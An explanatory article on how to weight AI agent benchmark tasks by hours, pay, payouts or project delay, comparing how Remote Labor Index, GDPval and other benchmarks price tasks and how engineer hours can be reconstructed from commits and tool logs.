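# Weighting AI Benchmark Tasks by Engineer Time or Economic Value

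## What it means to weight a task, and which quantity each weight measures

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps without a person directing each one. Some benchmarks use puzzles their makers invented, while others use work that someone was once paid to do, such as fixing a bug, making slides for a client or rebuilding a data pipeline. Paid work often leaves a record of the hours, money or project time it took, so an evaluator can either count the tasks the agent completes or add up those amounts for them.

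AI companies are handing part of their own research and engineering to agents, and people inside and outside these companies want to know how large that part could become. The answer depends partly on how the work is weighted. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic took the figure from internal records such as Slack messages, and a benchmark would measure the share differently, but both need a unit of work, because a quarter of the tasks may account for a tenth of the hours or half of the payroll.

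### The work of building a frontier model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model, one near the limit of what current AI can do, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding which ideas to try next). A good deal of this is ordinary software work. Anthropic's examples range from repairing an export button, through finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. Large training jobs need a different skill. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who spread an experiment over many machines, watch it for signs of failure and step in while it runs, largely by rules of thumb. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt at a complete list by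 the research institute Epoch AI, contains over sixty tasks in six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate), including keeping large computing clusters healthy and bringing a faltering run back on course. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its researchers' use of coding agents into these categories. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced.

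### From a finished ticket to a test item

Software teams usually track their work as tickets, short entries that describe a fault or a request. An engineer takes a ticket, changes the code, and submits the change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the main codebase. Once the ticket is finished, its description, the code as it stood before the change, and the change that solved the problem are enough to make a test.

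Monorepo-Bench, an internal benchmark described in OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, follows this procedure closely. The evaluators set the code back to its state before the change and give the agent a human-written prompt describing the change. The agent then edits the files with command-line tools and Python. When it stops, hidden unit tests (small programs that check one piece of behaviour each) run on the result, and the attempt succeeds only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, does much the same with resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each item has two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after, so that an agent cannot succeed by repairing one function and breaking another.

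The recipe relies on tickets and pull requests that people wrote for each other, often after a long exchange, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the description, the final code and the tests do not always match. The tests can also be too strict, because people wrote them to check one particular change and not every correct solution. The recipe also admits only work with a checkable result, so it can include the broken export button but not the decision about next quarter. No choice of weights can correct for that omission, since a task missing from the test adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the score. Chan and colleagues make a related complaint that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out work such as generating and ranking research ideas.

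### The pass rate and the weighted score

The usual result of such a test is the pass rate, the share of items the agent completes acceptably, with each item counting once. This can mislead when the items differ a lot in size. In an invented example, a team that trains models has ten tickets and has recorded, for each one, the original effort (the working hours people spent on it the first time), the pay of the engineer who did it, and the number of days the project was stalled waiting for it.

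| Ticket | Hours | Pay per hour | Days the project waited | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo in an error message | 0.5 | $80 | 0 | pass |
| Undo a library update that stops training jobs from starting | 0.5 | $80 | 2 | pass |
| Repair a dead button on a dashboard | 1 | $80 | 0 | pass |
| Add a missing unit test | 1 | $80 | 0 | pass |
| Add a column to a results page | 2 | $80 | 0 | pass |
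| Fix a crash in the log reader | 3 | $80 | 0 | pass |
| Convert a dataset to a new file format | 4 | $80 | 0 | pass |
| Speed up a slow data loader | 6 | $160 | 1 | pass |
| Find out why a training run slows down overnight | 12 | $160 | 2 | fail |
| Rebuild the data pipeline | 24 | $160 | 0 | fail |

The agent passes eight of the ten tickets, a pass rate of 80%. But people spent 18 hours on those eight and 54 hours on all ten, so the agent has covered a third of the work by time. The typo and the pipeline each count for ten points of the pass rate, although the typo took half an hour and the pipeline took three working days.

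A weighted score repairs this by giving each item a weight. Let *w* be the weight of an item, and let *s* be 1 if the agent completed it acceptably and 0 if not. Then

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

or in words, the sum of the weights of the completed items divided by the sum of all the weights. With every weight equal to 1 this is the pass rate again. With hours as weights it is 18/54. Where graders give partial credit, *s* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It can also be a success rate: Anthropic, in its Economic Index report of January 2026, used the same idea for whole occupations, weighting the tasks in each job by Claude's success rate and by the importance of the task within the job.

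Two properties of the formula are worth having in mind before anyone collects data for it. The first is that only relative weights matter. Multiplying all of them by the same number changes nothing, so a team that prices every engineer at $100 an hour gets exactly the same score as one that prices every engineer at $300, and both get the score they would have got from the hours alone. Pay matters only where it differs between items. The second property comes from rearranging the formula. If *P* is the pass rate and *w̄* the average weight,

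$$S = P + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where the covariance is positive if the agent tends to succeed on heavy items and negative if it tends to fail on them. For the ten tickets the average is 5.4 hours and the covariance is −2.52, which gives 0.80 − 0.47 = 0.33. If the agent's failures had nothing to do with length, the covariance would be close to zero and the weighted score would land near the pass rate, after a great deal of trouble spent finding out the hours. The gap between the two scores therefore depends on how far longer items defeat the agent more often, a tendency that also underlies the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

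A benchmark with real scores shows a gap of this kind, though a smaller one. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a project at the Chinese company Baidu, tested five models on 100 office tasks (documents, spreadsheets, slides) that took people 2.32 hours on average, and gave partial credit for each. They report an unweighted score, one weighted by hours and one weighted by an estimated market price. The two weighted results are plain sums, without the division by total weight, so the 34.73 for the model Qwen3.7-Plus means 34.73 hours' worth of work out of about 232. This is the kind of detail that *Work Agents* has in view: *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, treats time-weighted and price-weighted scores as a class of metric and asks evaluators to state where the weights come from, at what level they act (between tasks, or between requirements inside one task) and how the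 score is normalized. Dividing by the totals puts the three results on one scale:

| | Unweighted | Weighted by hours | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

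Every entry, including the human one, scores lower once tasks are weighted, because everyone did worse on long tasks. GLM-5.2 ranks first when all tasks count equally and fourth when they are weighted by hours, but this drop may not mean much, since its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was only 0.4 points on 100 tasks. MiniMax M3 ranks last when tasks count equally, third by hours, and last again by price, so hours and prices evidently measure different things. Zhou and colleagues explain that hours measure the time a junior worker needed, whereas a price also reflects how important the task is to the person who wants it done and what that person would pay.

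### Four quantities and their weights

So the evaluator has to choose the weight based on the quantity they want to estimate. The main options are below, with the score each gives for the ten invented tickets.

| Quantity to estimate | Weight for each item | Records needed | Score on the ten tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items | None (every item counts 1) | Pass or fail | 80% |
| Share of labour hours | Original effort | Hours worked | 33% |
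| Share of the wage or contract bill | Hours times pay, or the payout (the price a client paid a freelancer) | Hours and pay, or invoices | 25% |
| Time saved on a project | Delay cost (what the project loses for each day the item stays undone), times the days it waited | A history of which work held up which | 60% |

The table does not include lines of code, though every code change records them automatically. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity over quality.

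Weighting by hours makes sense for estimating how much of a team's working time an agent could have taken on. Any team understands hours, and they do not change with salaries. However, slow work gets extra weight. A ticket that took a week because the engineer misread it counts for more than it would have if an expert had finished it quickly.

An employer setting a budget will care more about cost. Weighting tasks by cost measures how much spending the agent's work could replace, and it accounts for differences in hourly rates. That is why the agent's score on the ten tickets drops from 33% to 25% once the two failed items carry the higher rate. Payouts have the added advantage that a client agreed to pay them. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes SWE-Lancer, a set of over 1,400 freelance software jobs with single payouts of up to $32,000. Brand and Burnham (2026)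 note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index also uses finished freelance projects, while experts devised the tasks in GDPval.

Weighting tasks by the delay they cause suits whoever is responsible for getting a model finished. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI argues that a failure at any part of the research process can constrain the entire loop, and small faults can do this as well as large ones. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag. On the invented list, the half-hour library fix accounts for two of the five lost days because nobody picked up the ticket at first, and the pipeline accounts for none because the old one kept running while the engineer wrote its replacement. OpenAI built a test on this idea, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 20 real bottlenecks that each delayed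 a major project by at least a day. It uses delay to select the tasks, not to weight them. That may be wise, because delays don't add up the way hours do. If two faults block the same project on the same days, fixing only one of them saves no time.

There are also reasonable arguments for leaving the items unweighted. Weights add their own errors, and in the office benchmark about 80% of the prices are expert estimates rather than prices anybody paid. Weighting also lets a single item decide the result. If the hidden tests for the pipeline ticket were too strict and rejected a correct solution, the agent's pass rate would fall by 10 points and its hour-weighted score by 44. The pass rate is already the right measure for someone who sends an agent many small requests and wants to know how likely it is to complete the next one.

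## How existing benchmarks attach hours and prices to tasks

Several benchmarks record what each task cost people in time or money. Their makers collected these records in different ways and rarely use them in the headline score. The Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, reports a dollar total beside an unweighted pass rate. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, assigns a dollar value to every task but leaves these values out of its headline score. The exception is OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the Baidu office benchmark from the previous section, where Zhou and colleagues give the weighted scores the same standing as the unweighted one.

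| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the hours | Source of the prices | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The freelancer's own report | The freelancer's fee, or an estimate of a fair one | Share of projects a client would accept |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | The task writer's own report | Hours times the occupation's median wage | Share of tasks on which the model beats or ties with an expert |
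| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 100 office tasks | The time a junior worker needed | Mostly expert estimates | Three scores: unweighted, by hours, by price |

### Where the tasks come from

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work instead of writing new tasks. They advertised jobs across 43 categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and the 358 people they hired supplied 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. The price recorded in the benchmark is what the work cost when the freelancer first did it, not the $41 paid for a copy. The final set has 240 projects, after several rounds of checking and the addition of some commissioned work and some projects found online. Each has a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. Examples include a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, a 3D model of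 a pair of earbuds and a browser game in which players merge falling objects.

Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. They left out back-end and desktop development because evaluators could not easily inspect the results in a web browser, and they also left out mobile development and software testing. They excluded content writing because AIs could already do many of these projects, so they expected to learn little from them. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it means that the $143,991 of work in the benchmark lacks some of the projects an agent could most easily be paid for. The share of that total an agent earns is therefore not the share of all freelance work it could do. It is an even worse estimate of the share of AI development it could do, since so much of the software work is missing.

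*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used national statistics to choose occupations. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, using the tasks listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on their own past work. OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from those 220.

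Pay determines which occupations are included but has no further effect on the result. Each occupation supplies five graded tasks, however much of the $3 trillion its workers earn. To estimate a share of wages, an evaluator would have to weight each occupation by its total pay before averaging, in addition to any weights for the tasks within it.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to build a general test on shares of GDP or on O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited number of fields where strong models pay off well. Their test covers eleven of these, including chip design, software engineering and recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems), and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. These fields are much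 closer to the work of an AI lab than GDPval's occupations are. But the revenue AI companies can expect from a field may differ greatly from what employers now spend on labour in it, and a lab needs the labour figure to estimate how much of its own engineering spending goes to work an agent could do.

### Hours that people reported themselves

People who knew the work reported the hours for both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. Freelancers gave a completion time for 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the researchers took the midpoint when someone gave a range. The mean is 28.9 hours and the median 11.5, and the longest project took 450 hours. To see whether this resembles ordinary freelance work, Mazeika and colleagues looked at 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers and found a similar average time.

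GDPval's tasks are shorter, with a mean of 8.63 hours and a median of 4 hours over the full set. The experts reported how long each task takes in practice, and other professionals in the same occupation checked the figures and corrected errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may still be too high or too low.

*GDPval* reports two sets of averages for its 220 released tasks. Its summary table has a mean of 9.49 hours and $398, while its cost analysis uses a mean of 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, and $361. The hours are 29% lower in the cost analysis, but the dollars are only 9% lower. If both sets used the same wages, some tasks must have lost a larger share of their time than others, because a uniform cut would have lowered the dollars by 29% too. A score weighted by hours could therefore change depending on which set an evaluator used. When Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues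 revised *GDPval* for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, they kept the 404 minutes and the $361 but changed their explanation of the dollar values. The first version multiplies the wage by an average estimated time, and the revised version multiplies it by the time that the task's own writer reported.

### Two ways to set a price

The Remote Labor Index prices a project at what the freelancer earned for it or, failing that, the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for redoing it from scratch. Prices are available for 95% of the projects, with a mean of $632.60 and a median of $200. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, so an older project carries slightly less weight than the same work would today.

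The freelancers' work histories allow a rough check on these prices. On average they had completed 89 jobs on Upwork, worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364, or about 26 hours and $260 per job. The average benchmark project took a similar 28.9 hours but cost more than twice as much. Dividing averages is crude, and the gap has several innocent explanations. People may have sold the researchers their best-paid work, or charged less in their first years on the platform. They may also have guessed high when they had to estimate a price. High guesses would distort the score if they affected only the projects that no client had paid for.

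Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the value of each GDPval task by multiplying its hours by the median hourly wage for the occupation, taken from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, because they have no invoices. The mean value over the full set is $391 and the median is $147. They note that their experts were unusually experienced, so the median wage probably understates what those experts would charge.

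GDPval uses the same wage for every task in an occupation, so weighting tasks by price within one occupation is the same as weighting them by hours, however difficult or urgent a task is. The prices only add information when the test combines occupations with different pay.

A fee can carry more information than that, because a client may pay extra for scarce skill or a tight deadline. In the Remote Labor Index, the correlation between log hours and log price is 0.785, so differences in hours account for about 62% (0.785 squared) of the variation in log price. Some of the rest is presumably value to the client, and some must be noise or differences in what freelancers can charge in different countries, but a benchmark has no way to separate these. Average price divided by average hours is about $22 in the Remote Labor Index and $45 in GDPval, so an evaluator who pooled the two sets and weighted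 tasks by price would count an hour of GDPval work about twice as heavily as an hour of Remote Labor Index work.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, weights each job by its payout, so no one has to estimate hours. Payouts range from $50 to $32,000, so one job at the highest payout counts as much as 640 at the lowest.

### Projects completed and dollars earned

The main score in the Remote Labor Index is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators compare the two and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. "Dollars earned" is the sum of the professionals' prices for the projects that pass, out of a possible $143,991. Another metric, autoflation, includes the agents' costs. The table shows the results at the benchmark's launch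 in October 2025. The number of projects is calculated from the automation rate and the total of 240.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 | Dollars per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
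| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| GPT-5 (controlling a desktop) | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Every agent has a smaller share of the dollars than of the projects because the projects it completed were cheaper than average, as the last column shows. The share of dollars equals the automation rate multiplied by the average price of the completed projects and divided by the average price of all projects. The 240 projects total $143,991, an average of $600 each, while the six that Manus completed averaged $287. Its 2.5% automation rate therefore becomes 2.5% × 287/600, or 1.2% of the dollars. The agents succeeded mostly at audio work, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. On this evidence, the agents of 2025 look about twice as useful to a client when measured by automation rate as when measured by dollars,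 although both figures are tiny.

Ranking models by dollars earned also changes their order. Grok 4 completed five projects, one more than the command-line version of GPT-5, but earned $322 less. GPT-5 controlling a desktop completed two projects and earned exactly as much as Grok 4. These counts are too small to show that GPT-5 is better at valuable work, since one more success at an average price would have put Grok 4 ahead. Mazeika and colleagues drop projects without a price from any calculation that needs one, so a pass on one of these projects counts towards the automation rate but adds nothing to the dollars earned.

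The sample is too small to separate most of the agents even by count. If the 240 projects were a random draw from a larger pool, six successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, and Gemini's two successes with a rate of up to 3%. Evaluator errors add to the uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass by hand. They also rechecked deliverables from 50 random projects for wrong rejections and found none, which leaves a possible error rate of up to 5.8%, higher than the best agent's score.

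The reported 94.4% agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the deliverables failed. Two people who each rejected 97 out of 100 deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. I would trust the hand checks more.

Weighting by price lowers scores less in the office benchmark than in the Remote Labor Index. The price-weighted scores of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested are between 76% and 89% of their unweighted scores, while in the Remote Labor Index the dollar share ranges from 18% to 72% of the automation rate. Partial credit probably explains part of the difference. A model that does half of an expensive office task gets half of the price, whereas an agent that delivers most of an expensive animation gets nothing. Partial credit also gives every task some influence on the result, so the ranking depends less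 on a few lucky passes. Its disadvantage is that half a deliverable may be worth nothing to the person who ordered it.

### The automation rate in 2026

The automation rate has risen considerably since then. In July 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, listed Anthropic's Fable 5 first at 15.8% (about 38 projects), with Opus 4.8 at 8.33% (about 20) and GPT-5.5 at 6.25% (about 15). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

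Better models do not account for all of this rise, because the test conditions also changed. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 per project and spent $2.34 on average, and those working on a virtual desktop had an hour by default. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents get up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor where the work needs one, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. An employer who wants to know what agents can do will prefer these conditions, but how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% they caused cannot be determined from the published scores.

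Scale Labs still defines dollars earned as one of its four main metrics, but the leaderboard ranks agents by automation rate alone and omits the dollar figure. That figure could vary widely depending on which projects an agent completed. If Fable 5's 38 completed projects had the same average price as the six that Manus completed, they would be worth about $10,900, or 7.6% of the total. At the average price of the whole benchmark, they would be worth close to 16%. A single success on the most expensive project, at $22,500, would add more than 15 percentage points. Comparing counts with dollars would be much more informative with 38 successes than it was with six.

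Grading would have to be reliable for the dollar figure to mean much, and the Center for AI Safety has shown how difficult it is to automate. Its researchers built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in the relevant software, and they tuned it on older agents so that it passed about as many projects as the human evaluators did. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
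|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One reason is that the judge, like the agents it grades, has trouble with professional software. For one interior-design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress. It would be a poor basis for a dollar total, because every false pass adds the full price of a project that the agent did not complete.

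### GDPval's unweighted win rate

Professionals from each task's occupation grade GDPval. They rank several unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human expert, after seeing the request and its reference files. A comparison takes over an hour on average. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable wins or ties, with every task counting equally. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as "just over half" of the tasks and corrected it to "just under half" in the revised paper.

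A price weight multiplies the grader's verdict, so the meaning of a weighted score depends on what counts as a failure. In the Remote Labor Index, a failure is work that a client would reject. In GDPval, a loss only means that the grader preferred the expert's version. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were for bad or catastrophic work, and in 23% the new expert thought the model's version was better. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so if roughly 71% of its losses were also usable, around four fifths of its deliverables were good enough to use. A weighted score should use the higher figure for someone who only needs acceptable work, and the 39% for someone who now gets expert quality and wants to keep it.

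Patwardhan and colleagues use the dollar values to compare the cost of a model with that of an expert, but not to calculate the headline win rate of 47.6%. Weighting by hours would lower that rate, because win rates are highest on tasks of up to two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer. The size of the drop would depend on the few very long tasks, and five tasks per occupation is a small sample for such weights.

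A benchmark that scores tasks by price can also credit an agent with work that a person has already done. GDPval's prompts contain the full context of the task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the reference files and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Brand and Burnham make a similar point about the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a third benchmark of digital work outside coding. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not imply that an agent could do a whole job. A freelancer's $2,000 fee may include days spent finding out what the client wanted, but the score credits the full $2,000 to an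 agent that starts with a finished brief.

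## Recovering the hours engineers spent from commits, reviews and tickets

A company that builds a benchmark from its own finished tickets rarely has a timesheet for them. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval used self-reported hours, but an engineer who closed 200 tickets last year will not remember how long each one took. The evaluator has to reconstruct the original effort from the ticket, the review and the commits. A commit is a saved set of code changes with its author's name and a timestamp, which records when the changes were saved but not how long the work took.

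### Linking the records and separating two kinds of time

The evaluator first links the records that belong to the same item. This is easy when a team puts the ticket number in the commit message or pull request title, as many do. Author names also need cleaning, because one engineer may commit from several addresses and automated scripts also make commits. For *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software* (2022), Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues merged 1,840 author identifiers into 1,410 people in the records of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. They also removed the bots, which had made almost a quarter of the commits.

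A ticket's dates give calendar time. *Code Red* (2022), a study of 39 commercial codebases, distinguishes lead time, which runs from the request to its completion, from cycle time, which covers only the period when the ticket is marked "In progress". Both include nights, weekends and hours spent on other tickets. The library fix in the invented list waited two days and took half an hour, so lead time would weight it at about 48 hours. Meta had a similar problem with an older metric that ran from the start of coding until the change was merged. According to *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025), that metric mixed engineering with release delays and counted the same hours twice when an engineer's changes overlapped. Calendar dates can still help limit which commits are counted toward a ticket, since commits from outside the "In progress" period may belong to other work.

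### Grouping commits into sessions

The usual way to estimate working time from commit timestamps is the session method, which assumes that commits close together in time come from one continuous stretch of work. The evaluator chooses a gap threshold and starts a new session whenever two consecutive commits by the same person are further apart than that. A session's length is the time from its first commit to its last, plus a fixed allowance for work done before the first commit.

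Suppose an engineer commits at 10:00, 10:40, 11:30, 15:00 and 15:30, and each session gets a one-hour allowance. With a two-hour threshold, the gap after 11:30 splits the day into sessions of 1.5 and 0.5 hours, and the two allowances bring the total to 4 hours. With a four-hour threshold, the day is one session of 5.5 hours, or 6.5 with its allowance. The timestamps don't show whether the engineer spent the 3.5-hour gap on the ticket, at lunch or on something else.

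The software that automates this method comes with quite different settings. *git-hours*, a free tool, uses a threshold of two hours and an allowance of two hours, and its documentation warns that the result may not be accurate enough for billing. *Git-time*, a similar tool, uses 90 minutes and 25 minutes. Applied to the same five commits, these settings give:

| Gap threshold | Allowance per session | Sessions | Hours |
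|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes (default in *Git-time*) | 25 minutes | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 | 4 |
| 2 hours (default in *git-hours*) | 2 hours | 2 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 | 6.5 |

The threshold still affects the estimate in a larger set of commits. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which describes a software reconstruction of the Atari games console, applies the method to the project's 373 commits. It gets 106 hours with a two-hour threshold, 137 with three hours and 162 with four. The paper calls the grouping insensitive to the exact threshold, although the highest estimate is 53% above the lowest.

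Raising every ticket's hours by 53% would leave a weighted score unchanged, but thresholds affect tickets unevenly. A ticket that someone finished in one burst gets the same hours under every threshold, while the hours for a ticket with several three-hour gaps can double. The allowance has a more predictable effect because it adds the same hour to a typo fix and to a morning's work on a data pipeline. This gives short tickets too much weight and moves the weighted score towards the pass rate.

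Many teams squash all the commits for a change into one when they merge it, and all six projects that Robles and colleagues studied recommended doing so. A single commit makes a session of zero length, so every ticket receives only the allowance, which is the same for all of them, and the "hour-weighted" score equals the pass rate. To avoid this, the evaluator should take the timestamps from the review system, which often keeps the original commits.

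*The standard coder* (2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a probabilistic model of each developer's habits. The model discounts weekends and hours when that person does not usually work, and treats a run of commits minutes apart as continuous coding. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) provides some evidence that commit times are good enough for learning such habits. At one company, commit activity and chat activity had a correlation of 0.74, and the working days inferred from the two started 15 minutes apart. The paper also cautions that a timestamp cannot show how much time went into a commit.

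### Adding reviewers and splitting parallel work

Reviewers' hours are also part of the original effort. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that draws on logs from more than 100 internal tools. The system groups an engineer's actions into a session when they occur on the same day, within ten minutes of each other, and concern the same task. For each code change, it separates coding time, reviewing time and "shepherding" time, which the author spends answering reviewers' comments.

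Timestamps of review comments alone leave out much of the time reviewers spend reading. When Google's researchers began logging switches to and from the review tool, measured review time rose by about two hours per engineer per week. It makes sense to record review hours separately, because a person may also have to review the agent's version of the change.

Engineers also work on several tickets at once, as *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* (2020) illustrates with a developer's changes over a few days. Running the session method separately for each ticket counts some hours twice. In the example above, suppose the commits at 10:00, 11:30 and 15:30 belong to ticket A and those at 10:40 and 15:00 to ticket B. With a two-hour threshold and a one-hour allowance, A gets 3.5 hours and B gets 2, for a total of 5.5, while the same method applied to all the commits together gives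 4.

Building the engineer's sessions first and then dividing them among tickets avoids this. Meta's method assigns each stretch of work to the commit that follows it. Ticket A gets the hour before 10:00, the 50 minutes before 11:30 and the half hour before 15:30, for a total of 2 hours 20 minutes. Ticket B gets 1 hour 40 minutes, and the two add up to 4 hours.

Sometimes the evaluator knows only how much each developer worked each month. Graves and Mockus, in *Identifying Productivity Drivers by Modeling Work Units Using Partial Data*, designed an algorithm for this kind of problem. Each developer's effort can be laid out in a table with a row for each change and a column for each month. The evaluator knows the column totals and knows that a cell is zero if the developer did not work on that change that month. The algorithm uses this information to fit a model of the unknown row totals,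 which are the effort spent on each change.

*Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (1998) applied this approach and found that fixing a fault took 80% more effort than adding a feature, after accounting for the size of the change. Changes to the same system also became 20% harder each year. Measuring effort by lines of code would therefore give bug fixes too little weight, even among changes by the same team.

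### Comparing recovered hours with people's own accounts

Any reconstruction needs to be checked against a sample of work whose time was recorded directly. The most thorough check at the level of single changes comes from Meta, for its metric Diff Authoring Time (a "diff" is Meta's term for a pull request). The metric uses data from the code editor, the version control system and the operating system, including which window an engineer is using and when they are inactive. Beller and colleagues recorded developers' screens for about 20 diffs from start to finish and compared the recordings with the metric second by second. Its average accuracy was over 90%. Some of the disagreements were the human annotators' mistakes, because developers sometimes switched tasks in less than a second.

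Twenty diffs is a small sample, and the team also used the recordings to tune the metric's settings, so its accuracy on new work is probably a little lower. In a broader survey, developers estimated their time on 968 diffs just after shipping them, and their estimates were generally close to the metric's but slightly higher. The published comparison is between the two distributions, so it is weaker evidence that the metric is right about any particular diff.

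Google's check covered whole days. Twenty-five engineers kept a diary for a day, and the researchers scored its agreement with the logs on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Activity | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Email | 0.84 |
| Reviewing code | 0.81 |
| Meetings | 0.74 |
| Looking things up while coding | 0.70 |
| Coding | 0.69 |
| All development work | 0.45 |

The mismatches came from tools without logs, unrecorded meetings, multitasking and forgotten diary entries. The researchers then met the 13 engineers with the lowest agreement, showed them the logs beside their diaries and recalculated the scores after any corrections. This may have removed real mistakes from the diaries, but it also encouraged people to agree with the logs. The scores measure whether both sources put the same kind of activity at the same time of day, not whether the system gave each ticket the right number of hours, which a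 benchmark needs.

Robles and colleagues estimated effort from commit counts, without tool logs. They asked developers in six open-source projects whether they worked full-time, and received 1,028 answers to 6,699 emails. For each project, they found the number of commits in six months that best separated full-time developers from the rest. Developers at or above this threshold count as six person-months of effort, and those below it count in proportion to their commits. For OpenStack the best threshold was 12 commits, where the number of full-time developers the model missed nearly equalled the number of others it wrongly counted as full-time. This gave 8,655 person-months for the project between 2010 and 2013, about half the 17,400 obtained by treating every contributor as full-time.

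The errors cancel out over a whole project, but not for one person. A full-time OpenStack developer with six commits is credited with three months of effort instead of six, and errors for single tickets would presumably be larger. The thresholds ranged from 12 commits in OpenStack to 36 or 37 in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Below the threshold, an OpenStack commit counts as half a month of work and a MediaWiki commit as about a sixth. Robles and colleagues suspect that stricter review and more squashing explain the difference, so an evaluator cannot reuse the conversion from a team that reviews and squashes commits differently.

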